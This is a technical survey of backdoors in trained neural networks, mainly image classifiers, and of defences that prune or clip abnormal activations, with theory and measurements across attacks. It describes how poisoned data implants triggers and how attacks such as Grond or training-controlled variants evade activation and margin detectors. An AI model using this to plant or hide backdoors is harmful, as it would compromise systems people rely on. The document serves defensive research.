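# Bounding internal activations to remove backdoors from trained neural networks

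## Backdoors, activations and the claim under test

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or alteration that an attacker chose in advance. On ordinary inputs, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor. When the trigger is present, it outputs the attacker's chosen class, called the target class, even though the rest of the input clearly indicates a different one. Backdoors can also occur in speech and text systems, but most experiments use image classifiers.

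The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They trained a traffic-sign classifier that recognised ordinary stop signs but labelled a stop sign with a small yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. They then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Attackers can insert backdoors like this because many users download a trained network, pay a company to train one, or gather training data from sources they cannot check.

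One family of defences is based on the outlier hypothesis, the idea that a few units inside the network respond abnormally strongly to the trigger. This would explain how a sticker can outweigh a whole stop sign in the network's decision. If the hypothesis is correct, a defender can disable the backdoor by deleting or capping those responses.

### From pixels to an answer

A colour image enters the classifier as a grid with three numbers for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a map called a channel. A channel in effect detects one feature, such as an edge at a certain angle in an early layer or a more complex shape in a later one. Many papers call a channel a neuron.

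The raw sum is the pre-activation. The network passes it through a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values alone, and the result is the activation. For a whole layer $l$ the computation is

$$a_l = \phi(W_l\, a_{l-1} + b_l),$$

where $a_{l-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the weights and offsets that training has settled, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. ReLU has a floor at zero and no ceiling. Nothing in its design prevents one channel from producing a value many times larger than its neighbours produce.

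Most modern networks apply batch normalisation between the filter and the ReLU. During training, this step takes each channel's values over a batch of images, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which the network uses after training, when images may arrive one at a time. These stored statistics therefore reflect the poisoned images as well as the clean ones. Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 in each group, and one training image in ten carries the trigger. The stored mean will be 0.5 and the stored variance 3.25, whereas clean images alone would have given a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

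The last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each class as a weighted sum of the activations it receives. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. That class's margin is its logit minus the next-highest logit.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues copied a fraction of the training images, put the trigger on the copies, labeled them with the attacker's target class and added them to the training set. They then trained the network as usual. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set made up of these copies. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce all the labels, including the false ones, and the easiest way to reproduce those is to learn to detect the trigger and link it to the target class.

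An attacker needs very little poisoned data to implant a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 images to a face-recognition set of about 600,000, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed 250 altered images for a success rate of around 90% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Testing on clean images does not expose the backdoor. In the handwritten-digit experiments in *BadNets*, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

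Eight attacks recur in tests of the defences. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first six in this list side by side on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*.

- The BadNets patch overwrites a few pixels, often a 3-by-3 square, with a fixed pattern.
- The blended pattern mixes a picture or patch into the image at low opacity.
- WaNet warping, which Nguyen and Tran introduced in *WaNet* (2021), bends the whole image slightly along a fixed, smooth field.
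- The input-aware attack uses a generator to make a different trigger for each image, and the attacker needs some control of the training process.
- Clean-label poisoning alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.
- The chessboard pattern brightens alternate pixels by 3 steps on a scale of 255.
- Narcissus also leaves the labels correct, and its trigger is a faint noise pattern that the attacker has optimised to resemble the target class.
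- Adap-Blend trains on varied, weaker versions of a blended trigger, leaves the correct label on some of the triggered images, and presents a stronger trigger at test time.

In most experiments, the trigger is meant to make the network classify inputs from all other classes as a single target class. Some use an all-to-all version, in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one.

### One stop sign, followed through

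Each output in the first layer depends only on the few pixels under the filter, so across the part of the stop sign that the sticker doesn't cover, the channels produce exactly the values they would have produced without it. Much of this similarity remains in the deeper layers. When Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of one traffic-sign network, they found three groups of channels that were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other channels.

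The trigger overrides the correct answer when the logits are added up. In a made-up example, the octagon and the lettering contribute 12 to "stop" and 4 to "speed limit", so "stop" leads by 8. The trigger channels then add 11 to "speed limit" and subtract 1 from "stop". "Speed limit" now wins by 15 to 11, although the octagon and the lettering still contribute as much to "stop" as before.

Those 11 points could come from one channel that contributes all 11 or from 110 channels that contribute a tenth of a point each, and the logits would be the same. The outlier hypothesis depends on something like the first arrangement, which is not always a safe assumption. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, suspect that the chessboard pattern works by shifting a fairly large set of channels by a moderate amount each.

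Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argued that the network picks up the features of the original class together with the trigger, which would leave the evidence for the true class intact. They showed that, among training images with the same label, the poisoned and the genuine ones form separate clusters in the last hidden layer. This proves that the network processes the two groups differently, but not that it still picks up the original class's features in the poisoned images. Activation clipping, which replaces every activation above a set bound with the bound, provides firmer evidence. In the 2023 experiments on the BadNets patch, the attacked networks gave the true class for under 1% of triggered images. With clipping and no change to the weights, they gave it for between 84% and 87%, depending on the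 method. Clipping adds no information about the image, so the evidence for the true class must have been in the network already. When the trigger changes every pixel, as a warp or a chessboard does, no part of the image is undisturbed, so the argument has to rest on the disturbance being small.

### Three measures of a repair

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. It leaves out images from the target class because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy on triggered inputs is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class.

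A low attack success rate is easy to get on its own. A network that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero, as long as the target class is not "frog". Clean accuracy rules out that kind of repair, but a network can classify clean images well and still assign triggered images to a wrong class other than the target. In a car, such a network might read a triggered stop sign as a warning sign, which is hardly better than reading it as the speed limit sign the attacker intended.

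The strongest defence in the 2023 comparison cut the chessboard pattern's attack success rate from 99% to 0.45% and kept clean accuracy at 89%, but accuracy on triggered inputs was only 67%. The defended network put close to a third of the triggered images in a class that was neither the true one nor the attacker's. The low success rate is partly due to the defence's design, because once it flags an image as triggered, it rules out the class the original network chose and picks the highest-scoring of the rest.

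### What the defender holds

The methods a defender can use depend on what they have to work with. A defender who has only the network's weights can still prune channels by setting their weights to zero. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, choose which channels to prune by estimating each one's channel Lipschitz constant without using any images. This constant is the largest ratio between a change in the channel's output and the change in the input that causes it.

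Other defenders also have a few clean images, but not the training set. They can prune the channels that stay dormant on those images, as *Fine-Pruning* (2018) proposed, or clip activations, since a small clean sample (50 images in the CIFAR-10 comparison) is enough to learn the bounds. They can also look for channels whose values are distributed abnormally. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues) compares each channel's statistics on clean images with those stored by batch normalisation during training.

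Other defenders have the poisoned training set but don't know which images are poisoned. They can run the whole set through the network and look for channels whose pre-activations fall into two groups instead of one.

None of these defenders has the trigger, so only researchers can use the most direct measure of a channel's part in a backdoor. This measure, the trigger-activated change, is the average change in the channel's output when a researcher adds the trigger to a set of images.

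These methods use different definitions of abnormal. A channel can have unusually large weights for its layer, exceed its own usual range, or show two groups of values where one would be normal, and none of these guarantees the others. For example, Tran and colleagues found that activation vectors from clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially in overall size but separated along one direction.

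### Three claims under one name

The literature often conflates three claims that differ greatly in strength. The tendency claim is that triggers usually drive some channels to abnormal values. The removal claim is that deleting or capping those abnormal responses disables the backdoor. The necessity claim, the strongest, is that no backdoor can work without them. For example, *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports higher activations in some neurons when the trigger is present, and proceeds directly to pruning by largest activation as the remedy.

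Measurement can settle whether backdoors tend to produce unusually large activations. A researcher runs the same images with and without the trigger through networks with many kinds of backdoor, and through a network without a backdoor for comparison. *UNIT* (2024) describes such a test on eleven attacks, including Adap-Blend, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In the backdoored networks, the chosen neurons had much larger activations on the triggered images, while in the network without a backdoor the two groups were indistinguishable. The test covered neurons already identified as responsible for the backdoor, so it shows that such neurons exist but not how much the rest of the network contributes. The claim would be refuted if a large share of ordinary, working attacks produced no outliers, or if networks without backdoors had outliers just as extreme. An exception or two would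 not refute it, because it is a claim about what usually happens.

Measurement alone cannot establish the removal claim, because an abnormal response may be a by-product of the backdoor or one of several routes to the same output. Testing the claim requires an intervention and a report of all three measures. A good experiment also has a control, in which removing the same number of other channels leaves the backdoor working. Otherwise the attack may have failed only because the network was damaged. Pruning and clipping test slightly different things. Pruning silences a channel whatever the size of its signal, so a successful pruning does not show that the size mattered. Clipping removes only the excess. If the excess is gone and the network still predicts the target class when the trigger is present, the removal claim is false for that attack.

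The necessity claim covers every backdoor, so successful repairs cannot prove it. Defenders test the attacks that exist, and attackers had little reason to avoid outliers before anyone looked for them. A proof would have to rest on how networks compute or learn. A single backdoor would refute the claim if it had a high attack success rate and normal clean accuracy while its activations stayed within the clean range in every layer. An attacker who controls training can penalise large activations directly, which an attacker who only adds images to the data set cannot do. A counterexample built with control of training would refute the claim as stated, but a narrower claim about backdoors that arise from poisoned data and ordinary training could still hold.

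In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the tendency claim but against the necessity claim. They examined twelve common attacks and concluded that attacks designed to be stealthy in other respects still leave prominent backdoor neurons. They then built an attack, Grond, that repeatedly prunes such neurons during training so that the backdoor spreads through the whole network.

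## Arguments that a trigger must produce large internal signals

*MM-BD* (Wang et al.) gives the closest thing to a proof that a trigger must produce large internal signals. Its short argument shows that a trigger's total contribution to the logits must be large, but not that any single channel must respond strongly.

### A contribution of at least 2τ

The argument uses a single-layer linear classifier, so the logit of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w_c \cdot x$. It assumes that for every training example, including the poisoned ones, the logit of the example's label exceeds every other logit by at least some $\tau > 0$.

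Take a clean image $x_s$ from a source class $s$, and the attacker's copy of it with a trigger $v$ added and the target class $t$ as its label. The clean image gives

$$w_s \cdot x_s - w_t \cdot x_s \ge \tau,$$

and the poisoned copy gives

$$w_t \cdot (x_s + v) - w_s \cdot (x_s + v) \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains $x_s$ and leaves

$$w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \ge 2\tau.$$

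The first $\tau$ cancels the source class's lead, and the second gives the target class a lead. In the stop-sign example, "stop" led by 8 before the sticker and trailed by 4 after it, so the sticker contributed 12. The smaller margin is 4, and 12 is well above twice that, which is 8.

The bound is, if anything, too low. In a linear model, a trigger contributes the same amount to every image, so it must overcome the lead of the most confidently classified poisoned image, and that lead may be several times $\tau$.

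Wang and colleagues also conclude, less securely, that the target class has a larger maximum margin than the other classes, where a class's maximum margin is the largest that any possible input can produce for it. They note that the target class's maximum margin is at least $2\tau$, while ordinary examples guarantee only $\tau$ for the other classes. But a larger lower bound does not imply a larger maximum, since some input may well give an ordinary class a margin of $5\tau$.

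*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) extends the inequality to deep networks by treating the network as approximately linear around each clean image. For a small additive trigger, the slope of the target-minus-source logit in the trigger's direction must then exceed $2\tau$. The approximation fails when the trigger switches a ReLU on. For example, if a channel's pre-activation is −1 on the clean image and 4 with the trigger, its slope at the clean image is zero, so the linear estimate omits the channel's contribution.

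A weaker statement holds without approximation for any network and any kind of trigger. On a poisoned training image, the trigger raises the target-minus-source logit from $-\tau$ or below to $\tau$ or above, a shift of at least $2\tau$. In a deep network, though, the size of the shift can vary from image to image.

### A large sum without a large unit

The last layer of a deep network is linear in the activations it receives. If $\Delta a_k$ is the change that the trigger causes in activation $k$, then

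$$\sum_k (w_{t,k} - w_{s,k})\,\Delta a_k \ge 2\tau.$$

This is a condition on a sum. Suppose $\tau$ is 5, so the sum must reach 10. Suppose also that each channel's weight is 0.1 higher for the target class than for the source class, and that each channel's activation has a standard deviation of 2 across clean images.

| Channels sharing the work | Rise needed in each | Rise in standard deviations |
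|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Overriding the source class requires a large sum across channels, but not necessarily an outlier in any one of them. A single channel supplying the whole sum would be a clear outlier, but if a hundred channels contributed, each would stay well within its ordinary range, and a cap at the top of that range would rarely change their activations.

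A defender can still detect the trigger by looking at the hundred channels jointly. The trigger shifts their combined contribution to the logit difference by 10. If the channels vary independently on clean images, that contribution has a standard deviation of 2, so the shift is five standard deviations. This is consistent with the separation along one direction that Tran and colleagues found.

The chessboard trigger seems to be a real example of a large sum built from modest individual activations. Wang and colleagues searched for each class's maximum margin and flagged a network when one class's margin stood out. On CIFAR-10 they caught 26 or 27 of every 30 networks with a chessboard backdoor, depending on the number of source classes, and wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean ones. Wang and colleagues later found that this trigger raises the channels' largest activations only slightly.

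Even the total need not look abnormal compared with the other classes. *MM-BD* tested an attack with full control of training that lowered the target class's maximum margin and raised those of the other classes. The backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96%, clean accuracy was about 89%, and the detector found nothing unusual. This is consistent with the $2\tau$ inequality, which does not limit the other classes' margins. *MM-BD* also trained a clean network with an artificially inflated margin for one class, and the detector flagged it with near certainty.

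### Whether training concentrates the effect

Training might put a backdoor in a few channels even if arithmetic does not force it there. Wang and colleagues argue that training overfits to the trigger because the trigger repeats exactly. Images of birds vary in species, pose, distance and lighting, while the attacker's patch is the same in every poisoned image. A network can therefore learn the patch from few examples, and the repetition then drives up the target logit through abnormally large activations and pushes the other logits down.

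Evidence of the second effect comes from a network with a one-pixel backdoor and "deer" as the target. A search for an input that maximised the "deer" logit also made the other logits much lower than in a clean network, although lowering them was not part of the search objective.

A toy model illustrates the explanation. Its inputs are points on a plane, divided into three classes of 500 training samples each. Each class is a mixture of many Gaussian clusters, to imitate the variety of natural features. The researchers added either 10 or 100 poisoned samples labelled as class 3 and trained a network with three hidden layers. Clean accuracy was nearly 91% in both cases, and the attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned samples and 99% with 100. Class 3 had an abnormally large maximum margin in both cases, and this was more obvious with 100 poisoned samples. The plots show margins at the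 output, so they do not show whether a few hidden units or many produced them.

There is also a limit to how far repetition can push the response, because an example that the network already classifies easily has little further influence on the weights. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, worked this out for linear classifiers on two classes of Gaussian data. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the trigger in the training images. With a squared-error loss, the weight that the classifier learns along the trigger's direction is approximately

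$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The weight rises, peaks and then falls. The trigger's contribution to the score of a poisoned training image is $\alpha h(\alpha)$, which levels off at $A/C$, and their expressions for the constants put that ratio between 1 and 2. The loss pulls every margin towards 1, so the trigger ends up contributing at most about twice the margin that training aims for. That is the $2\tau$ of the earlier argument, this time as a ceiling.

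The logistic loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows, so the contribution can keep growing too, but no faster than the logarithm of $\alpha$. Flynn and colleagues saw a matching pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. With the test trigger held fixed, the attack success rate peaked at a moderate training strength and declined at higher strengths.

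Another result is more favourable to the outlier hypothesis. The squared-error classifier responds most to a trigger of fixed strength when the trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least, where even a modest shift is far outside the clean range. But that direction may run across many pixels, so this result too concerns a combination of values.

A linear classifier cannot develop a unit that specialises in the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, add one such unit, which gives the score

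$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c.$$

Training on clean data leaves $\beta$ at zero, while training on poisoned data makes it proportional to the poisoned fraction $\pi$ and to $\alpha^2$. The unit also squares its input, so the trigger's contribution grows as $\pi\alpha^4$, compared with $\pi\alpha^2$ in the linear model. An attacker who cuts the number of poisoned samples a hundredfold needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the model with the extra unit. On Gaussian data fitted to handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the extra unit and 15% without it.

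This is the best theoretical reason to expect strong trigger detectors, and it shows that linear estimates can badly understate how readily a network learns a backdoor. The steep growth stops for very strong triggers, where $\beta$ shrinks as $1/\alpha^2$ and the contribution levels off. The more serious limitation is that the model has only one nonlinear unit, which Seddik and Seddik set before training to the best direction for detecting the trigger. The model therefore cannot show whether a layer of 500 channels would detect the trigger with one channel or spread the detection across several.

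### The most a channel can respond

The channel Lipschitz constant limits how much a channel's output can change for a given change in the input. Zheng and colleagues bound this constant using only the weights.

Suppose two inputs differ by a vector $z$. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns that difference into $Wz$, and the layer's offsets cancel. The greatest factor by which the layer can lengthen any difference is its spectral norm,

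$$\sigma(W) = \max_{z \ne 0} \frac{\|Wz\|}{\|z\|}.$$

ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so its factor is at most 1. A difference that passes through several layers therefore grows by at most the product of their spectral norms. Channel $k$ in layer $l$ then takes a weighted sum with its own weights $w_k^{(l)}$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum is at most the length of those weights times the length of the difference that arrives. Putting the steps together gives

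$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big) \le \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to the channel's output. If two earlier layers have spectral norms of 2 and 3 and the channel's own weights have length 1.5, the bound is 9. A trigger that changes the image by a distance of 0.5 can then change the channel by 4.5 at most.

A trigger may not change a channel at all, even when the channel's Lipschitz bound is high. The product of the layers' spectral norms is reached only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 2 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the spectral norms is 4, yet the two layers together shrink every difference to a fifth of its length, so the bound is twenty times too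 high. Even an exact Lipschitz constant would describe only the worst input change, which could be an edge or a texture unrelated to the trigger. A high bound therefore does little to show that a channel responds strongly to a trigger, although a low bound does prove that the channel cannot respond much to a small one.

All channels in a layer share the same product, so ranking them by the bound is the same as ranking them by their own weights. For convolutional layers, Zheng and colleagues also replace the exact spectral norm with that of a reshaped weight matrix, which is faster to compute but does not guarantee an upper bound. Their pruning rule therefore relies on an observed correlation between these numbers and the trigger's effect.

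By the $2\tau$ argument, the whole network's Lipschitz constant for the logit difference must be at least $2\tau$ divided by the distance that the trigger moves the image. With $\tau$ at 5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the chessboard moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.46, which requires a constant of at least 22. A 3-by-3 patch that changes each of its 27 values by 0.5 moves the image by 2.6 and requires a constant of only about 4. The chessboard needs the more sensitive network even though it barely raises individual activations, so high overall sensitivity is not evidence of a few extreme channels.

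### The least the weights must change

A backdoor is also a change to the weights, and recent theory sets a minimum size for such a change. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that any weight change $\Delta\theta$ that alters the predicted class of a given input must satisfy

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L_\theta\,\|\Delta\theta\|,$$

where $\gamma$ is the input's original margin and $L_\theta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the logits with respect to the weights. A more confident prediction takes a larger change to overturn.

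For a single layer they find the smallest change exactly. If the layer receives activations $z$ and its output must move by $d$, the solution for one input is

$$\Delta W = \frac{d\,z^{\top}}{\|z\|^2},$$

with size $\|d\|/\|z\|$. This solution alters every incoming connection in proportion to the activation it carries. The cheapest edit, in the usual sum-of-squares sense, is therefore a spread-out one unless the activations are already concentrated in a few channels. Larger activations do allow a smaller edit, but only their combined length counts, and a hundred channels at 1 have the same length as one channel at 10.

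Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network by training one layer at a time to flip a prediction. In the last two layers, the smallest successful changes had sizes of 0.110 and 0.112, compared with theoretical minimums of 0.104 and 0.105. No change below the minimum succeeded in any layer.

The general bound is much looser. In a test on a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that stays dormant until the network is pruned, one image had a margin of 2.55. At 10% pruning, the right-hand side of the inequality was 1.61, too small for the class to change. The class changed at 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 73. The guarantee at 10% also depends on an estimate of $L_\theta$ at the current weights, but the theorem needs a value that holds throughout the change.

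The exact formula covers one layer and requires the later layers to be invertible near the values in question. ReLU and pooling often violate this condition, and the formula then gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. Both results give how far the weights must move for particular inputs, but neither gives a minimum for any channel's activation.

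## Measurements of activations inside backdoored networks

The inequalities set a minimum for a trigger's total effect but do not determine how many channels it is spread across. To find out, researchers run the same images through a network with and without the trigger and record how much each channel's activation changes.

### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues express the result as one number per channel, the trigger-activated change:

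$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \big\|F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\|_2.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of test images, $\delta(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, and $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the map that channel $k$ of layer $l$ produces. For each image, the formula takes the difference between the maps for $x$ and $\delta(x)$, squares every entry, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It then averages the results over the images.

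A high value means that the trigger affects the channel, but not necessarily that it produces a spike. In a 4-by-4 map, a rise of 0.5 at all sixteen positions gives a change of 2, and so does a rise of 2 at a single position. A fall counts the same as a rise of the same size. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) averages the signed differences in its version for language models, so a unit that rises by 2 on half the inputs and falls by 2 on the other half scores zero, where the formula above would give 2.

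A channel's trigger-activated change also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a channel's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on it by ten leaves every prediction the same but makes the change ten times larger. A large change is therefore informative only when compared with the channel's ordinary range or with the next layer's weights on it.

A defender cannot calculate any of this, because only the attacker knows $\delta$. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) therefore calls it an "oracle metric", and treats it as a measure of each neuron's contribution to the attack. This goes a little too far, because a channel can change a lot and contribute nothing if the later layers give it equal weight for the target class and the true class.

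### Large changes and high Lipschitz bounds

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and plotted each channel's trigger-activated change against the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, layer by layer. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of those channels had abnormally high bounds. This is the evidence for using the weights to identify backdoor-related channels when the trigger is unavailable. However, it comes from one attack on one architecture, and some strongly affected channels had ordinary bounds.

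Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten attacks on four datasets and included networks without a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the highest channel bound was 4.92 in a clean ResNet-18 and 4.64 in a network with a BadNets backdoor that worked every time. Clean networks evidently have high-bound channels too, so the height of the bound alone does not identify a backdoor channel. Such a channel might still stand out from the others in its layer, which is the comparison that Zheng and colleagues make.

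The bound is also a weaker guide to which channels the trigger affects than a ranking based on unlearning, in which the defender retrains the network to get clean images wrong. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) ranked neurons by how much their weights moved during unlearning. They compared five rankings, including this one, by how many of the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change each recovered. The unlearning ranking beat the Lipschitz ranking at every cut-off.

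Even a perfect correlation would not show that the backdoor depends on the channels in question. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models on poisoned data left a trace in certain weights that identified the trigger. Restoring all of those weights to their earlier values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the backdoor did not depend on the trace.

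### How the pattern differs between attacks

Xu and colleagues calculated trigger-activated change for 512 channels in the last block of a ResNet-18, for a range of attacks. The values were substantially higher in backdoored networks than in clean ones. In the common attacks, a few channels had much higher values than the rest.

Using a second measurement that needs no trigger, they found that some backdoors stand out more than others. They trained a mask to split the features entering the final classifier into one part that classifies clean images correctly and another that classifies them as badly as possible. If the second part produces a very high error, the network contains a strong signal that pushes images away from their true class. The error was very high for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, which makes its trigger by reducing the number of colour levels in the image.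 It was lower for Narcissus and Adap-Blend.

Xu and colleagues suspect that a trigger that barely alters the image needs a more prominent response inside the network to compensate. Tajalli and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. The table gives the largest trigger-activated change in the last convolutional layer and the highest bound in any layer for their ResNet-18 networks. The attacker poisons 5% of the training data in every attack except DFBA, which poisons nothing and writes a path one channel wide directly into the weights. In DFST, the attacker also controls training and discourages the network from relying on simple features.

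| Attack | Attack success rate | Distance the trigger moves an image | Largest trigger-activated change | Highest Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 6.09 |
| BadNets | 100% | 2.84 | 3.90 | 6.59 |
| Blended | 99.8% | 4.92 | 3.05 | 6.49 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 1.42 | 10.7 | 6.33 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 0.53 | 8.50 | 9.42 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 9.98 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| DFST | 100% | 10.8 | 6.41 | 6.16 |
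| Grond | 92.9% | 1.62 | 2.43 | 3.60 |
| DFBA | 100% | 2.99 | 413 | 17.8 |

The largest change divided by the distance is about 16 for BppAttack, 7.5 for WaNet, 1.4 for BadNets and 0.6 for the blended pattern. Among the attacks that poison training data, the two faintest triggers cause the largest changes for their size. Across attacks, the largest change correlates poorly with the Lipschitz bound. WaNet's largest change is nearly three times that of BadNets, but its highest bound is slightly lower.

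The largest change varies widely between attacks. It was 413 for DFBA, as one would expect when the attacker sets the weights by hand and has no reason to keep the change small. At the low end, it was 2.15 for Narcissus with only 0.3% of the data poisoned, and that attack still succeeded 99% of the time. Grond had a slightly larger change of 2.30 at the same poisoning rate, even though it was designed to avoid prominent channels and Narcissus only alters some training images.

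Unexpectedly, BadNets produced a larger maximum change with 0.3% of the data poisoned than with 5% on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the change was 8.03 at 0.3% and 3.90 at 5%. This seems to count against the idea that repetition of the trigger alone inflates the response, though differences between individual training runs could account for some of the effect.

Some of the change is not caused by the backdoor, because a trigger that alters much of the image will change activations in any network. Tajalli and colleagues therefore divide each channel's change by the change in the corresponding channel of a clean network, multiply by the Lipschitz bound and average over the layer. On this score, BadNets rises to 16.2 and DFST drops to 3.7, which reverses their order in the table. The correction is sensible in principle, but it pairs channels by position, and channel 40 may detect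 different features in two trained networks. They also treat the bound as a measure of a channel's influence on later layers, although it includes none of those layers' weights.

### Average activity and extreme values

Lin and colleagues reported that neurons in backdoored networks are more "active" than those in clean ones, meaning that they have larger gradient norms, so small changes to their weights change the network's error more. They measured this during one pass of unlearning on clean images, in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 variant trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The attacks were BadNets, WaNet, the input-aware attack and SSBA, the last two of which give each image its own trigger.

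Large gradients do not establish that activations are large, so the researchers also averaged each neuron's output over clean images and over triggered ones. The highest average was 0.57 in a clean network and 1.71 in a backdoored one. When they retrained the backdoored network to stop responding to the trigger, the averages on triggered images fell and those on clean images hardly changed. This connects the raised activations to the backdoor more closely than a scatter plot can. But the retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, so it does not isolate the large activations as the cause.

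A channel's average activation can triple without any extreme values. Suppose a channel outputs 5 on every ship and 0 on the other nine classes of CIFAR-10, so its average over clean images is 0.5. If the trigger makes it output 1.7 on every image, the average more than triples, but every triggered value is still well below the 5 it outputs on an ordinary ship. Capping the channel at 5 would therefore leave the backdoor intact. Testing the outlier hypothesis requires comparing triggered activations with the top of the channel's clean range, which an average doesn't show. Plots of whole distributions, like those in *UNIT*, are more useful.

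The older paper *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* measured activations in 128 channels of a final convolutional layer using several norms. Some norms add up all the entries and so respond to a small general increase, while the infinity norm keeps only the largest entry. Adding the trigger raised the maximum under every norm, and most under the infinity norm. This suggests that the trigger increases a few large values rather than raising all values slightly, at least in the network tested.

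### Malware classifiers and a game-playing agent

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, looked for the same effect in a classifier that labels Windows programs as malicious or benign. The trigger is a particular combination of feature values that makes malware pass as benign. They trained one network of four fully connected layers on poisoned data and another on clean data, and then scored each neuron by its backdoor sensitivity,

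$$\zeta(f,l,k) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(f) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}\big(f_{-\{(l,k)\}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the network's average error on triggered samples, measured against their true labels, and $f_{-\{(l,k)\}}$ is the network without neuron $k$ of layer $l$. A high score means deleting the neuron helps the network recognise triggered malware.

One experiment compared the activations of the top 20% of neurons in each layer on malware with and without the trigger. In the backdoored network, the two distributions differed, and the difference grew from layer to layer. They stayed close in the clean network and in the backdoored network after repair.

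As in the *UNIT* test, the selection of neurons makes this result less surprising than it looks, and a gap among the top 20% is little evidence of one among the other 80%. The clean network is also a weak control, because Nguyen and colleagues measured the same neurons they had picked in the backdoored one. A fairer test would have picked the clean network's own top 20% by the same rule. The plots show a shift between distributions, but that shift may or may not take any neuron beyond its normal range.

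The evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, has a different weakness. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained an agent to cross a grid and reach a goal without stepping in lava. The backdoor's trigger was a cross formed by some of the lava squares, which made the agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent did as well as a clean one, at about 95%.

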